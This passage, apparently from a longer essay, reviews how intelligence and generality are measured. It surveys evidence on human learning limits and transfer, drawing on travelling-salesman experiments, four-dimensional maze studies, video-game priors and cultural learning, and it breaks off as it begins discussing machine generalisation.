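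The choice of machine matters less for prediction. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), changing the machine changes the number of mistakes in predicting a computable sequence by at most a constant. AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor sees the right answer after each guess, whereas an agent sees only what follows from the action it took, and a bad early action can rule out better ones later. Researchers could insist on a "natural" machine, defined as one that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, but they would then have to choose the standard machine.

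Universal intelligence and Chollet's measure therefore both depend on someone's choice of which tasks count. Chollet's assessor chooses the tasks openly, so critics can argue about whether they are the right ones. With universal intelligence, the choice is hidden in a programming language, so it is harder to see which tasks are favoured.

The two measures also treat preparation differently. Universal intelligence rewards wide scope, regardless of how far the agent has had to go beyond its preparation. A program could therefore score highly by storing good strategies that its developers had worked out for the simplest few thousand environments. Chollet's formula divides by what the system already knows, so it would give this program a low score. Universal intelligence also can't be calculated exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as a theoretical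 definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

### Separating generality from capability

In a 2021 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argued that any system with limited resources must fail at some level of difficulty, so a general system is one that succeeds at nearly every task up to that level. To apply this, a researcher plots how often the system succeeds at each level of difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve, and generality is higher when the curve falls more sharply from success to failure.

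Suppose tasks are sorted into ten levels of difficulty. One system solves every task on levels 1 to 5 and none above. Another solves half the tasks on every level. They have the same capability, but the first is far more general because its failures depend only on difficulty. The second, like a specialist, fails at some easy tasks and solves some very hard ones.

The researchers applied their measures to people, other animals and AI systems, using several cognitive and perceptual tests. They found that a very specialised system may be highly capable and a general one may not be, so a high average score does not by itself show generality.

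How general people or computers appear depends on which tasks the researcher includes and how they measure difficulty. If the difficulty of a task is the proportion of people who fail it, people will tend to look general, because they usually succeed at the tasks rated easy. Computers will look patchy, as Moravec's paradox suggests. A scale based on the amount of computation each task requires could make people look patchy instead.

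### What it could mean for human intelligence to be bounded

Human intelligence is bounded if "bounded" means that people can't learn every possible function. LeCun's counting argument and the no free lunch theorem are decisive in this sense, but the same limit applies to every other learner.

A learner has to favour some patterns, but the same patterns can occur in hunting, chemistry and card games, so people aren't necessarily confined to the kinds of task they evolved for. The photograph networks that learned about airline delays are a small example of a learner built for one domain being useful in another.

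The claim is empirical if it means that people can't learn some tasks that have a pattern, even with plenty of time and examples, while another learner can. The odd-number rule is such a task for a learner that can consider only one feature at a time. A fair test of people would need a rule that is just as short and places little demand on memory.

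## Where human learning and problem solving break down

Chollet's examples of human limits include multiplying ten-digit numbers mentally, solving certain route-planning problems and doing anything in four dimensions. People may do badly at these tasks for different reasons.

A person may fail to solve a problem because they lack memory or speed. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100 single-digit multiplications and many additions. Hardly anyone can keep track of all that in their head, but a twelve-year-old can do the calculation on paper.

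A person may also learn slowly because they lack suitable priors. When their usual assumptions don't fit the task, they have to discover by trial and error what they would normally take for granted. Practice should help with this, though working on paper may not help much.

In other cases, a person may be unable to learn the task at all, however much paper, time and practice they get. Chomsky's example of a rat in a prime-number maze is meant to illustrate this kind of inability.

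Evidence that people learn some tasks slowly would support Chollet's view, but it wouldn't count against Hassabis's, because he sets no limit on time or data. Refuting Hassabis would require a learnable task that people cannot learn at all.

### Short tours and long tours

In the travelling-salesman problem, a salesman must visit every town on a map once and return home by the shortest route. Ten towns allow 181,440 different routes, and twenty allow about 61 quadrillion. Nobody knows a method guaranteed to find the shortest route quickly when there are many towns.

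People are surprisingly good at small versions of the traveling salesman problem. Chollet claims that they find nearly optimal tours, citing *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem* (MacGregor and Ormerod, 1996), which tested people on maps of 10 and 20 points. *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* (Dry, Lee and colleagues, 2006) found that the average time people took grew roughly in proportion to the number of points, although the number of possible tours grows far faster. *Planning Your Route* reports that other researchers found people's tours get only slightly longer, relative to the shortest ones, as the maps get bigger.

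People seem to rely heavily on vision to solve the travelling salesperson problem. In an experiment described in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025), participants grouped the points on a map into clusters and also drew a tour of the same points. On 52 per cent of trials, the tour followed the person's own clusters perfectly. The researchers propose that people see the clusters first, find a short path through each, and then join the paths.

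As evidence for a limit, Chollet says that people looking for the longest tour instead of the shortest do worse than one of the simplest methods available, which is to go each time to the farthest town not yet visited. He cites a review by MacGregor and Chu (2011), *Human Performance on the Traveling Salesman and Related Problems*.

Finding the shortest tour and finding the longest make a good comparison because the two tasks are equally easy to state and use the same map. If no two towns are more than 100 km apart, replacing every distance d with 100 − d turns the longest tour into the shortest. A program that finds shortest tours from a table of distances can therefore find longest ones with no other change. A person looking at a map can't use this trick, because the new distances don't match what they see.

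People looking for the shortest tour of a set of towns have a visual cue that is missing when they look for the longest. On a flat map, the shortest tour never crosses itself (unless all the towns lie on one line), so anyone who sees a crossing knows they can do better. For example, if four towns lie at the corners of a 3 km by 4 km rectangle, the shortest tour follows the edge and is 14 km long. The longest follows both 4 km sides and both diagonals, crosses itself in the middle, and is 18 km long. On a large map, the longest tour is usually a tangle, with no similar cue to help people find it.

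Chollet attributes the difference to evolution, since our ancestors had to find their way around. But people also spend their lives taking short routes and almost never look for long ones, so we can't tell from this result how much of the difference is inherited and how much comes from practice. Practice and feedback might help a good deal. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, Acuña and Parada (2010) told 28 participants how long their tours were and let them try again on 28 ordinary shortest-tour problems. A fair test of the longest tour would give people the same feedback and repeated attempts, over weeks if necessary.

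Acuña and Parada also suggest that people do well partly because few travelling salesman problems are very hard, and a sensible method can focus on the parts of a tour most likely to need improvement. If so, good performance on short tours is weaker evidence of a special ability to navigate than it appears.

Chollet adds that people can do no better than random search on some problems where distance doesn't work in the ordinary way. But in a 2010 study by Walwyn and Navarro, people found nearly optimal tours even when the salesman could travel only along a grid of streets, so that the distance between two towns was the number of blocks east or west plus the number north or south. They did slightly better on normal maps. A grid still looks much like ordinary space, though, and a bare table of distances would be a harder test.

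We risk explaining every success by evolution after the fact. *Supervised learning from human performance at the computationally hard problem* points out that people do well on some hard problems with no obvious survival value, including certain children's computer games. It suggests that these games may resemble activities for which people evolved good strategies. That may be true, but almost any game resembles something our ancestors did, so the explanation needs to predict which games people will find hard before they play them.

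### Mazes in four dimensions

Chollet says people are excellent at navigating in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four or more. *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (Aflalo and Graziano, 2008) reports an experiment directly relevant to this claim.

They wrote a computer game in which five adults travelled along a corridor with three right-angled bends. The corridor could run left or right, up or down, forward or back, or along a fourth dimension perpendicular to the other three, whose two directions the researchers called "hot" and "cold". The screen showed a perspective view in which objects further towards hot were redder and objects further towards cold were bluer. To a beginner, a corridor that turned towards hot looked like a dead end.

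The players could only move forward, move back or turn, so they had to turn at every bend. After a turn, a stretch of corridor that had been ahead of them could be above them, to their left or on their cold side. They therefore couldn't treat temperature as a separate label attached to a three-dimensional maze.

At the end of the corridor, players had to point straight back to the hidden start, and the game showed them how many degrees they were off. Random pointing gives an average error of 90°. A more important benchmark is 28°, the average error of a simulated player with a perfect sense of three dimensions and no sense of the fourth.

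To see where a figure like that comes from, suppose the four stretches of corridor are 4, 3, 5 and 6 steps long, all at right angles to one another. The straight-line distance from the end back to the start is √(16 + 9 + 25 + 36), or about 9.3 steps. A player who ignores the first stretch but gets everything else right will aim at a spot 4 steps from the start and be wrong by about 26°.

The players practised at home, typically for between 15 minutes and an hour a day over several weeks:

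| Player | 4D mazes | Total time | Error in first ten | Error in last ten | Error in last ten 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 323 min | 97° | 16° | 17° |
| 2 | 82 | 189 min | 79° | 16° | 13° |
| 3 | 52 | 98 min | 64° | 8° | 12° |
| 4 | 62 | 242 min | 62° | 17° | 7° |
| 5 | 164 | 215 min | 73° | 28° | 15° |

Four of the five ended up performing clearly better than three-dimensional skill alone would allow. They probably hadn't memorised the answers, because the game drew from 100 mazes and Player 3 needed only about 30 attempts to reach this level. Aflalo and Graziano conclude that the brain may navigate by flexible rules about distance and rotation rather than by a built-in map of three-dimensional space.

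The psychologist Ranxiao Frances Wang objected that a player could solve the mazes without picturing them in four dimensions (reported in Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020, *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces*). For example, the player could count the steps in each stretch, keep track of its current orientation, and work out the direction by algebra.

This is a serious objection to a claim about the brain's sense of space. It matters less to the question of whether human intelligence is bounded by domain, because someone who reaches the right answer by algebra has still learned the task. But if the objection holds, the players' success would look more like mathematics than a new kind of navigation.

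### Other tests of four-dimensional judgement

Later researchers tried to rule out such shortcuts. In a study by Ambinder and colleagues, which Ogmen and colleagues review, four adults examined four-dimensional counterparts of the tetrahedron in slices, as if moving through them along the fourth dimension. They judged the distance between two corners or the angle of a surface, and received no feedback. Their answers tended to increase with the correct values, which accounted for between 29 and 81 per cent of the variation in the answers, depending on the person and the condition.

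But a length has only one dimension and an angle only two, so Wang asked three adults to judge hypervolume, the four-dimensional equivalent of volume. Their estimates also followed the true values, although other researchers questioned whether even judging hypervolume requires a four-dimensional representation.

In another study, twelve people spent up to three hours rotating a four-dimensional cube whose eight sides had different colours. Eight of them then steered successfully between points in four-dimensional space on at least 70 per cent of attempts. Seven correctly answered at least 70 per cent of questions such as which colour was opposite green.

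In *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* (2023), six students, including an author of the paper, watched two moving shapes through a virtual-reality headset and had to say which one was rotating without bending. The researchers excluded one student who was close to guessing. The others were right between 65 and 83 per cent of the time, and did about as well with four-dimensional cubes as with ordinary ones. When they could move their heads to look around the shapes, they scored 90 per cent or more.

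Failing to find a difference between three and four dimensions in only five people doesn't prove that there isn't one. In the second experiment, the number of dimensions did affect how quickly participants responded. The researchers call the ability "3 1/2 D perception" because participants could use four-dimensional information but gave no sign of fully experiencing a four-dimensional world.

These studies are all small, and their participants were mostly students, but together they show that "effectively unable" is too strong. People start badly, as one would expect if their priors suit three dimensions, but many can become competent at simple four-dimensional tasks within a few hours.

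### A video game without its clues

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives the most direct measurement of how much priors help people. The researchers built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, jumps over spikes, avoids a pink monster, fetches a key and opens a door. They told players only to finish quickly using the arrow keys, without explaining the goal.

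They then changed how the game looked, while the layout, the rewards and the shortest route stayed the same. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version:

| What the researchers changed | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 min | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 min | 6 |
| Objects became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 min | 11.1 |
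| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 min | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading pictures, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 min | 13.7 |
| Every platform and ladder also looked different from the rest | 7.6 min | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hid the plain blocks | 7.7 min | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues disappeared together | 20 min | 40 |

Players took somewhat longer when they could no longer recognise a key or a monster, and longer still when they couldn't tell which things were objects or assume that similar-looking things behave alike. Dubey and colleagues note that infants acquire these general assumptions earlier than the specific ones, which fits the theory of core knowledge.

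In the last version, players moved almost at random. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. The researchers also built a version with reversed gravity and shuffled keys, which they found extremely hard even after hundreds of attempts at an earlier version.

To check whether the altered games were just more confusing to look at, Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions of a smaller game to a program that learned by trial and error and started with almost no knowledge of the world. Hiding the meaning of objects, their locations or the difference between platforms and empty space made no significant difference to the program. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked similar, which the researchers attribute to the design of its network. The results support their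 explanation, but each figure averages only five runs and leaves out any in which the program failed.

People without their priors still seem to do better than this program. On a small game with its clues intact, people needed about 3,000 actions and the program about 4 million. At the same rate of play, 20 minutes is roughly 60,000 actions, and that was on a larger game that the learning programs of the time could not solve. Even in the hardest version that the 120 players faced, though, they had some useful knowledge, because gravity and the arrow keys worked as usual.

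Priors can also stop people from exploring. In another of the researchers' games, a princess was clearly visible and extra rewards were hidden in empty space. All 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players missed the hidden rewards because they had no reason to suspect that there was anything to learn, not because their memory was weak or the rule was hard.

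### Scrambled pictures

LeCun imagines an operation on an infant's optic nerve that would scramble what the infant sees in a fixed way. Suppose someone cuts every photograph in a collection into tiny squares and rearranges the squares of each one in the same random order. Each picture would look like static, but no information would be lost, because anybody who knew the order could put the squares back.

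Rearranging the pixels the same way in every image doesn't make learning any harder for a fully connected neural network. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each pixel by a separate weight and adds up the results. For example, if a picture has four pixels, 1, 0, 0 and 1, and a unit has the weights 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the total is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Putting the pixels in the order third, first, fourth, second gives 0, 1, 1 and 0. A unit with its weights in that same order, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, again gets 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

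Training preserves this match. The usual method changes each weight by an amount that depends on the network's error and on the pixel attached to that weight. If two networks start with matching weights, and one trains on normal pictures while the other trains on the scrambled versions, they will make identical predictions throughout. Developers normally choose the starting weights at random, without regard to position, so on average the network learns equally well from any fixed order of pixels.

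A convolutional network, which is designed for photographs, applies the same small set of weights to each patch of neighbouring pixels. Scrambling the pixels breaks up these patches, so the network loses much of its advantage. Dubey and colleagues' program used a convolutional network, and they think that is why it performed poorly when similar things no longer looked alike.

People resemble the convolutional network in this respect. They recognise a cat in a normal photograph at a glance but see only noise in the scrambled one. The main problem is that they can no longer rely on neighbouring points belonging together. Memory matters less, because the picture stays in front of them.

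The nearest evidence on how much someone could learn with months of practice comes from people who wore glasses that turned the world upside down. Ogmen and colleagues describe how the wearers struggled at first but became able to ride a bicycle through city streets, even though the world generally never came to look the right way up. This is an impressive adaptation to a change that humans did not evolve to handle. But turning a picture over is a much milder change than scrambling it, because every point keeps the same neighbours.

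The fully connected network is also not an example of a more intelligent learner. It handles both arrangements equally well because it starts with no built-in assumption that nearby pixels are related, so it has to learn everything about normal photographs from examples.

### Languages that nobody speaks

Chomsky and many linguists who follow him think children are born with expectations about grammar. On this view, all known languages have rules that refer to phrases and their structure, and none has a rule that requires speakers to count words. If so, a grammar based on counting would be a good place to look for a limit on what humans can learn.

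In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught some rules of Italian to about a dozen native German speakers and some rules of Japanese to about a dozen others. They also taught both groups invented rules that used the same vocabulary. One of these put the negative word after the third word of every sentence, which in English would give "my old aunt not sings" and "she sings loudly not today".

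The participants learned the invented rules as well as they learned the real ones. But Musso and colleagues' brain scans showed that activity in Broca's area, a region important for language, increased as people learned the real rules and not as they learned the invented ones.

Someone who believes in an innate grammar can argue that the language system rejected the impossible rules and that people solved them as puzzles instead. A simpler possible explanation is that the participants were adults who already spoke a language with ordinary grammar, so the real rules were more like what they knew. Counting words may also use different parts of the brain from grouping them into phrases, regardless of what people are born expecting. Nor can a test of a handful of rules show whether a child could grow up speaking such a language fluently.

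On either explanation, a specialised brain system may have a limit that the whole person doesn't share. This weakens the argument that because the mind has specialised parts, as Cosmides and Tooby describe, a person can't learn outside those specialities.

### Slow learning or no learning

Of the participants in these experiments, Player 5 in the four-dimensional mazes came closest to showing a limit on learning. After more than 160 mazes, this player's error was still 28°, exactly what perfect three-dimensional skill would produce. Aflalo and Graziano say they can't tell whether Player 5 needed more practice or would never have learned. Ogmen and colleagues suggest that perhaps only some people can build four-dimensional representations, or that people may lose the ability in early childhood.

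No experiment that lasts a few hours can settle whether people are unable to learn a task, because very slow learning looks the same as no learning until somebody improves. One person's failure is also little evidence of a limit on the species when four others succeeded. The longest-tour results don't show that people would still fail after long practice with pencil and paper. The mazes and the invented grammar rules turned out to be learnable.

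The evidence mostly suggests that people learn slowly when they lack suitable priors, and that limits of memory and speed add to the difficulty when problems are large. That is enough to support Chollet's claim that people learn much more efficiently in some domains than in others. The best candidate for something people can't acquire at all may be the experience of seeing in four dimensions, as opposed to the ability to answer questions about them, but nobody has yet tested whether a child who grew up playing with four-dimensional objects would acquire it.

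## How far human learning carries over to new tasks

People can learn their way around a four-dimensional maze, which shows that practice can make up for unsuitable priors. But extreme generalisation requires that past experience help with a strange new task, not only that people eventually learn it.

In psychology, transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance at another. Transfer is near if the tasks are alike, as when a driver switches to another model of car, and far if they are not. Psychologists have looked for far transfer for more than a century and have often found little of it.

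### Marking letters

Around 1900, teachers often defended subjects such as Latin as training for the mind in general. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested a modest version of this idea. Five people went through a book marking every word that contained both an e and an s, until they had improved considerably. Before and after this training, they did similar tasks, such as marking misspelled words or words with other pairs of letters. On these tasks they improved less than on the one they had practised, and more in speed than in accuracy. Accuracy rose most when the new pair of letters included an e or an s.

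After about 250 minutes of marking English verbs, another participant needed 30 per cent less time and made half as many errors. The same person was hardly faster at marking other parts of speech than before the training, and made 50 errors instead of 15.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only if the two have elements in common, such as looking out for the letter s. They called their experiments rough, and many had only one participant. They also recognised that they had measured how well people did a second task, not how quickly people could learn it. Someone might do no better on the first day of the second task and still improve faster afterwards.

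### The general and the doctor

Marking letters teaches people little that they could use in other tasks. Gick and Holyoak (1980) came closer to testing extreme generalisation in *Analogical Problem Solving*, using an abstract idea that fits two very different situations.

In one study, students worked on the radiation problem, a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue in their way. Weak rays would harm neither. The doctor can solve the problem by aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that their effects add up only where they meet.

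Some students had first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but mines under them will explode if a large force passes. The general divides his army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them all arrive together.

| What the students had | Students | Found the solution, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
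| The general's story and two unrelated ones | 15 | 20% |
| The general's story alone | 17 | 41% |
| The general's story, two unrelated ones, and a hint that one of the three might help | 12 | 92% |

The 15 students who read three stories without a hint remembered the general's story as well as the 12 who were given a hint. But 12 of the 15 said it had not occurred to them to use a story, and Gick and Holyoak thought that probably only one had noticed that the general's story resembled the problem and used it to find the solution.

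These groups were small, but later work is consistent with their results. According to Pedone and colleagues' (2001) summary of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, about 10 per cent of people solve the problem with no story, about 30 per cent solve it with a story, and roughly another 50 per cent solve it after a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the 1980 work and also found that a hint helped.

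The students could apply an idea from warfare to medicine, but most of them didn't think to do so without a hint. Much of their success therefore depended on being told that one of three stories they had just read might be useful. Someone facing a new task, by contrast, has a lifetime of memories to search and usually nobody to say that any of them will help.

The students also relied on the two problems being alike, not just the solutions. In another version of the story, the general splits up his army in the same way, but to put on an impressive parade for a dictator. Even with a hint, only 49 per cent of students who read this version solved the radiation problem, compared with 76 per cent of those who read about the attack.

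Experts may behave similarly. In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on meetings at molecular biology laboratories and found that the scientists often used analogies, but nearly always took them from elsewhere in biology.

### Nine kinds of distance

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that the dispute about far transfer has lasted so long because researchers compare unlike cases. They list nine ways in which these cases can differ. Three concern what a person transfers: the kind of skill, the change in performance that researchers look for, and how much the person has to remember unprompted. The other six concern the setting: the field of knowledge, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose, whether the person works alone or with others, and the medium, such as writing or speech.

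By this scheme, the radiation problem is far from the general's story in its field of knowledge but near in almost every other respect, since students were given both on paper within about an hour. If chess lessons at school made someone better at running a company twenty years later, that transfer would be far in almost every respect.

Barnett and Ceci conclude that looking for a single figure for far transfer is misguided. They find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions but say that nobody has tested the conditions that matter for many important questions. Their scheme also complicates the idea of distance from past experience, because a task can be familiar in one way and strange in another.

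### Chess, music and memory training

Many parents and schools hope that chess or music will improve children's minds in general. Good chess players tend to score above average on cognitive tests, but this may be because clever people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it.

Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled experiments in which children learned chess or music, or practised tasks that use working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. Chess had an overall effect of 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The effect was 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working-memory training.

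These benefits mostly disappeared in better experiments. A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active one does some other engaging activity, which allows for the excitement of doing something new and the expectation that it will help:

| Training and what researchers tested | Effect against passive controls | Effect against active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Music, tested on thinking and schoolwork | 0.25 | 0.03 |
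| Working memory, tested on other abilities | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, tested on other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Only one of the chess experiments had an active control group, and it found an effect of 0.10.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined meta-analyses covering nearly 22,000 participants, including adults and people who trained on video games. After adjusting for expectations and publication bias, it found that working-memory training had an effect of 0.19 on other memory tasks and 0.01 on everything else. *Working memory training in typically developing children* (Sala and Gobet) found that children benefited more on memory tasks that more closely resembled the training, as Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected.

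Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, consider the matter settled, but *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* disagrees about music. It reanalyses the data behind Sala and Gobet (2020), in *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children*, reports a significant benefit, and argues that the original analysis treated near transfer differently in the music and control groups.

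Sala and colleagues go further than their evidence when they call the failure of trained skills to generalise "an invariant of human cognition", because the training they studied was short compared with years of school. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. The gain might be far transfer, though earlier work by Ritchie and others suggests that schooling improves particular skills and not the g factor.

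### Learning in minutes

Although people who train on one task seldom get better at others, they can pick up some new tasks quickly. In 2017 Brenden Lake and colleagues compared a professional games tester with a 2015 AI program at Atari video games. The program had practised each game for about 924 hours and the tester for about two. In *Frostbite*, where the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo, the program scored less than a tenth of what the tester did.

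Pedro Tsividis and colleagues reported in 2017 that ordinary players can also learn to play Atari games well in minutes. In 2021 they had people play 90 Atari-style games, and the players again needed only minutes to learn a new one.

The Third Thumb, a robotic thumb worn on the side of the hand near the little finger, is a stranger test because it gives people an extra body part. The wearer moves it by pressing down with the big toes. In 2024 Dani Clode and colleagues published results from 596 visitors to a science exhibition, aged 3 to 96. Within a minute, 98 per cent of them could use it to move objects.

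Neither human evolution nor their own lives had prepared the visitors to control a thumb with their toes, but they used it for a very familiar task, picking up pegs or pieces of foam. Video game designers also want people to be able to play their games, so all these tests stay within a human range of tasks.

### Rewired brains

Experiments on ferrets suggest that this flexibility comes partly from the cortex's ability to adapt to the input it receives. Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into a part of the brain that normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. As the ferrets grew up, cells in their auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do, though their arrangement was less orderly.

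In a study published in 2000, the researchers rewired only one half of each ferret's brain. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light, using lights that only the normal half could detect. When a light then appeared where only the rewired half could detect it, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for lights. The auditory cortex had evidently learned to process some visual information.

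People can also learn to use one sense in place of another. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues connected a camera to 400 vibrating points on the back of a chair, so that a blind person sitting in it could feel a rough picture. With practice, blind people learned to recognise objects such as a cup or a telephone.

This counts against the idea that each area of cortex can process only one kind of input, but the change of input was milder than in LeCun's thought experiment about an infant's optic nerve. Neighbouring points in the picture were still next to each other on the person's back, and the ferrets' new connections also kept much of the layout of the visual scene.

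The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that classic studies of brain reorganisation don't show cortex taking on completely new functions. In their view, learning strengthens abilities the tissue already had. If they are right, the ferret experiments show that the auditory cortex was less specialised than it looked, but not that it could have learned any function.

### Why both findings can be true

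Suppose a learner needs 20 hours to become competent at any of a hundred skills, however many of the others it has already learned. Learning chess would not help it cook, so an experiment on transfer would find no effect, but it could still learn all hundred skills in 2,000 hours. Sala and colleagues similarly attribute people's excellence in several fields to learning faster than others, not to skill transferring from one field to the next.

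In the Third Thumb experiment, Clode and colleagues found that almost everyone could use the device, a robotic extra thumb. They found no clear evidence that people with practised hands, such as musicians, did better than others.

The imaginary learner has wide scope but could not achieve extreme generalisation, because nothing it learned would help it with a new task. People must carry something over from past experience, or they could not learn a video game in minutes. Much of it is probably knowledge that nearly everyone has, about objects, pictures, counting and following instructions. This would explain why players slowed down so much when Dubey and colleagues removed a game's visual clues.

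Experiments on training cannot detect the benefits of such knowledge. If everyone in both groups can read, comparing them cannot show how much reading helps. The experiments show only that a few more weeks of specialised training add little to what people already have.

Past learning can also help people learn faster without improving their first attempt, as Thorndike and Woodworth suspected. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow published an experiment in which monkeys solved hundreds of puzzles. Each puzzle used a new pair of objects, with food always under the same one. At first the monkeys needed several attempts to learn which object to choose. After a few hundred puzzles, they were nearly always right on the second attempt. They had learned how to approach puzzles of this kind, since remembering an old pair didn't help with a new one.

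Schools may have similar effects on people. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes school superintendents who wanted their students to "learn for themselves" after leaving school. A test of how well former students do a new task on their first attempt would largely miss this ability.

### The part that culture plays

The psychologist Detterman (1993) argues that people don't regularly transfer what they learn, and jokes that universities are full of professors trying to make one significant transfer. He admits, though, that the progress of civilisation looks like a history of transfer, with inventors constantly applying old principles to new situations.

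Both observations could be correct if people share their rare successes. Suppose each person who knows the general's story has a one in 15 chance of seeing how it helps the doctor. In a group of 50 people who think independently, the chance that at least one person sees it is about 97 per cent. That person can then tell the others, which helps them much more than Gick and Holyoak's hint would. The whole group will soon be able to treat tumours this way, although almost none of them could have made the connection alone.

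The anthropologist Joseph Henrich develops this argument much more fully in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He holds that people owe their success mainly to cumulative culture, a body of knowledge and techniques that each generation inherits and adds to, and that nobody could work out in full in a lifetime.

One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who became stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people lived there comfortably and ate cakes made from nardoo, a kind of fern. The explorers learned to gather nardoo but apparently not how to prepare it safely, and it probably poisoned them slowly. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

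Three starving men are hardly a fair test of individual intelligence, but their story shows how badly people can do on a problem with slow and confusing feedback, even one that others solved long ago.

Maxime Derex and colleagues studied the same process under better conditions in 2019. Participants took turns in a chain, moving weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. Each had five attempts, and the next person saw the results of the last two. After five people, the wheels were considerably faster, but later participants understood no better than earlier ones why some wheels were fast. A group can therefore produce a good solution that none of its members can explain.

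Chollet accepts part of this argument. In his 2017 essay, he placed most human intelligence outside the brain, in civilisation. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he says that pooling people over time, or giving them tools, makes them more general, but he considers this gain incremental and fundamentally different from universality. He doesn't say how large the gain is, and it seems very large when comparing a lone forager with the organisations that build aircraft.

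### What culture needs from individuals

Culture can't explain everything, because other animals don't benefit from it to the same extent. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave a three-stage puzzle box to groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. Each stage built on the one before and gave a better reward. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the third stage in 30 hours, and no capuchin reached it in 53. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours.

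The children taught and copied one another and shared their rewards, which the other animals rarely or never did. This fits Henrich's view that humans are specialists in learning from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues found some support for this view. Two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but much better on social problems, including learning from a demonstration.

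But learning from others is an unusually broad speciality. A child has to be able to learn whatever the local culture contains, from tracking animals to writing software, and evolution could not have prepared anyone for software in particular. Deutsch goes further and argues that people can't simply copy ideas, because they can't see a teacher's thoughts. He thinks learners have to guess what the teacher means and correct the guess, which requires the same creativity as discovering something.

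That argument is persuasive for calculus, but less so for the wheels, where people could improve a design without understanding it. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that children acquire even the ability to imitate from the people around them. If she is right, culture supplies some of the general learning ability that Deutsch attributes to individuals.

### One person's share

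There is good evidence that an ordinary person can learn a very wide range of skills that other people have worked out and can teach. An individual can also handle an unfamiliar game, tool or kitchen without a teacher. There is much weaker evidence that an individual can often apply an idea from one field to a distant one without being prompted. When somebody does, culture preserves the result, and later generations easily believe that they could have thought of it themselves.

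Under Chollet's formula, lessons count as experience, so someone who learns calculus from a textbook would likewise score lower than someone who invents it.

An experiment could test whether culture helps mainly by providing extra time or also by letting different minds share ideas. A computer could generate small artificial worlds with short hidden rules, so that no existing culture would have solutions to them. Some volunteers would each work alone on one world for 40 hours. Others would work in chains of eight, with each person spending five hours on a world and then passing notes to the next, so that the total time was the same. If the lone volunteers did as well as the chains, the advantage of culture would lie mainly in the extra time. If the chains did better, sharing ideas would be adding something more.

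Afterwards, everyone would enter a new world with different rules, and the researchers would compare how quickly they and untrained people learned it. They could vary how much the old and new worlds had in common, and give hints to half the volunteers. This would show how far one person's learning carries over, and how much of the difficulty lies in noticing that the earlier learning is relevant.

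Even this experiment could not show what a person could do without any culture, because the volunteers would already have language, arithmetic and years of school. It could measure only what one educated person adds to what they have already learned.

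## Whether machines now generalise broadly within a domain

People bring years of schooling and everyday experience to a new task. Developers can give a machine something comparable by training it on an enormous number of examples, but this makes its successes hard to interpret. A robot that tidies a stranger's kitchen may be handling unforeseen situations, or it may have been trained on very similar kitchens.

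In 2019, Chollet gave driving anywhere and making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen as examples of broad generalisation, which he thought arguably no AI system had reached. Seven years later, driverless taxis carry passengers in more than a dozen American cities, and robots do chores in homes they have never entered before. Both are big advances, but neither clearly meets his standard.

For each kind of machine, it helps to ask whether its makers could have foreseen the situation, whether a person stepped in, and how narrowly the makers had limited the range of tasks in advance. AI agents that operate a computer are a useful third case because their tasks vary much more than driving tasks do.

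### Self-driving cars

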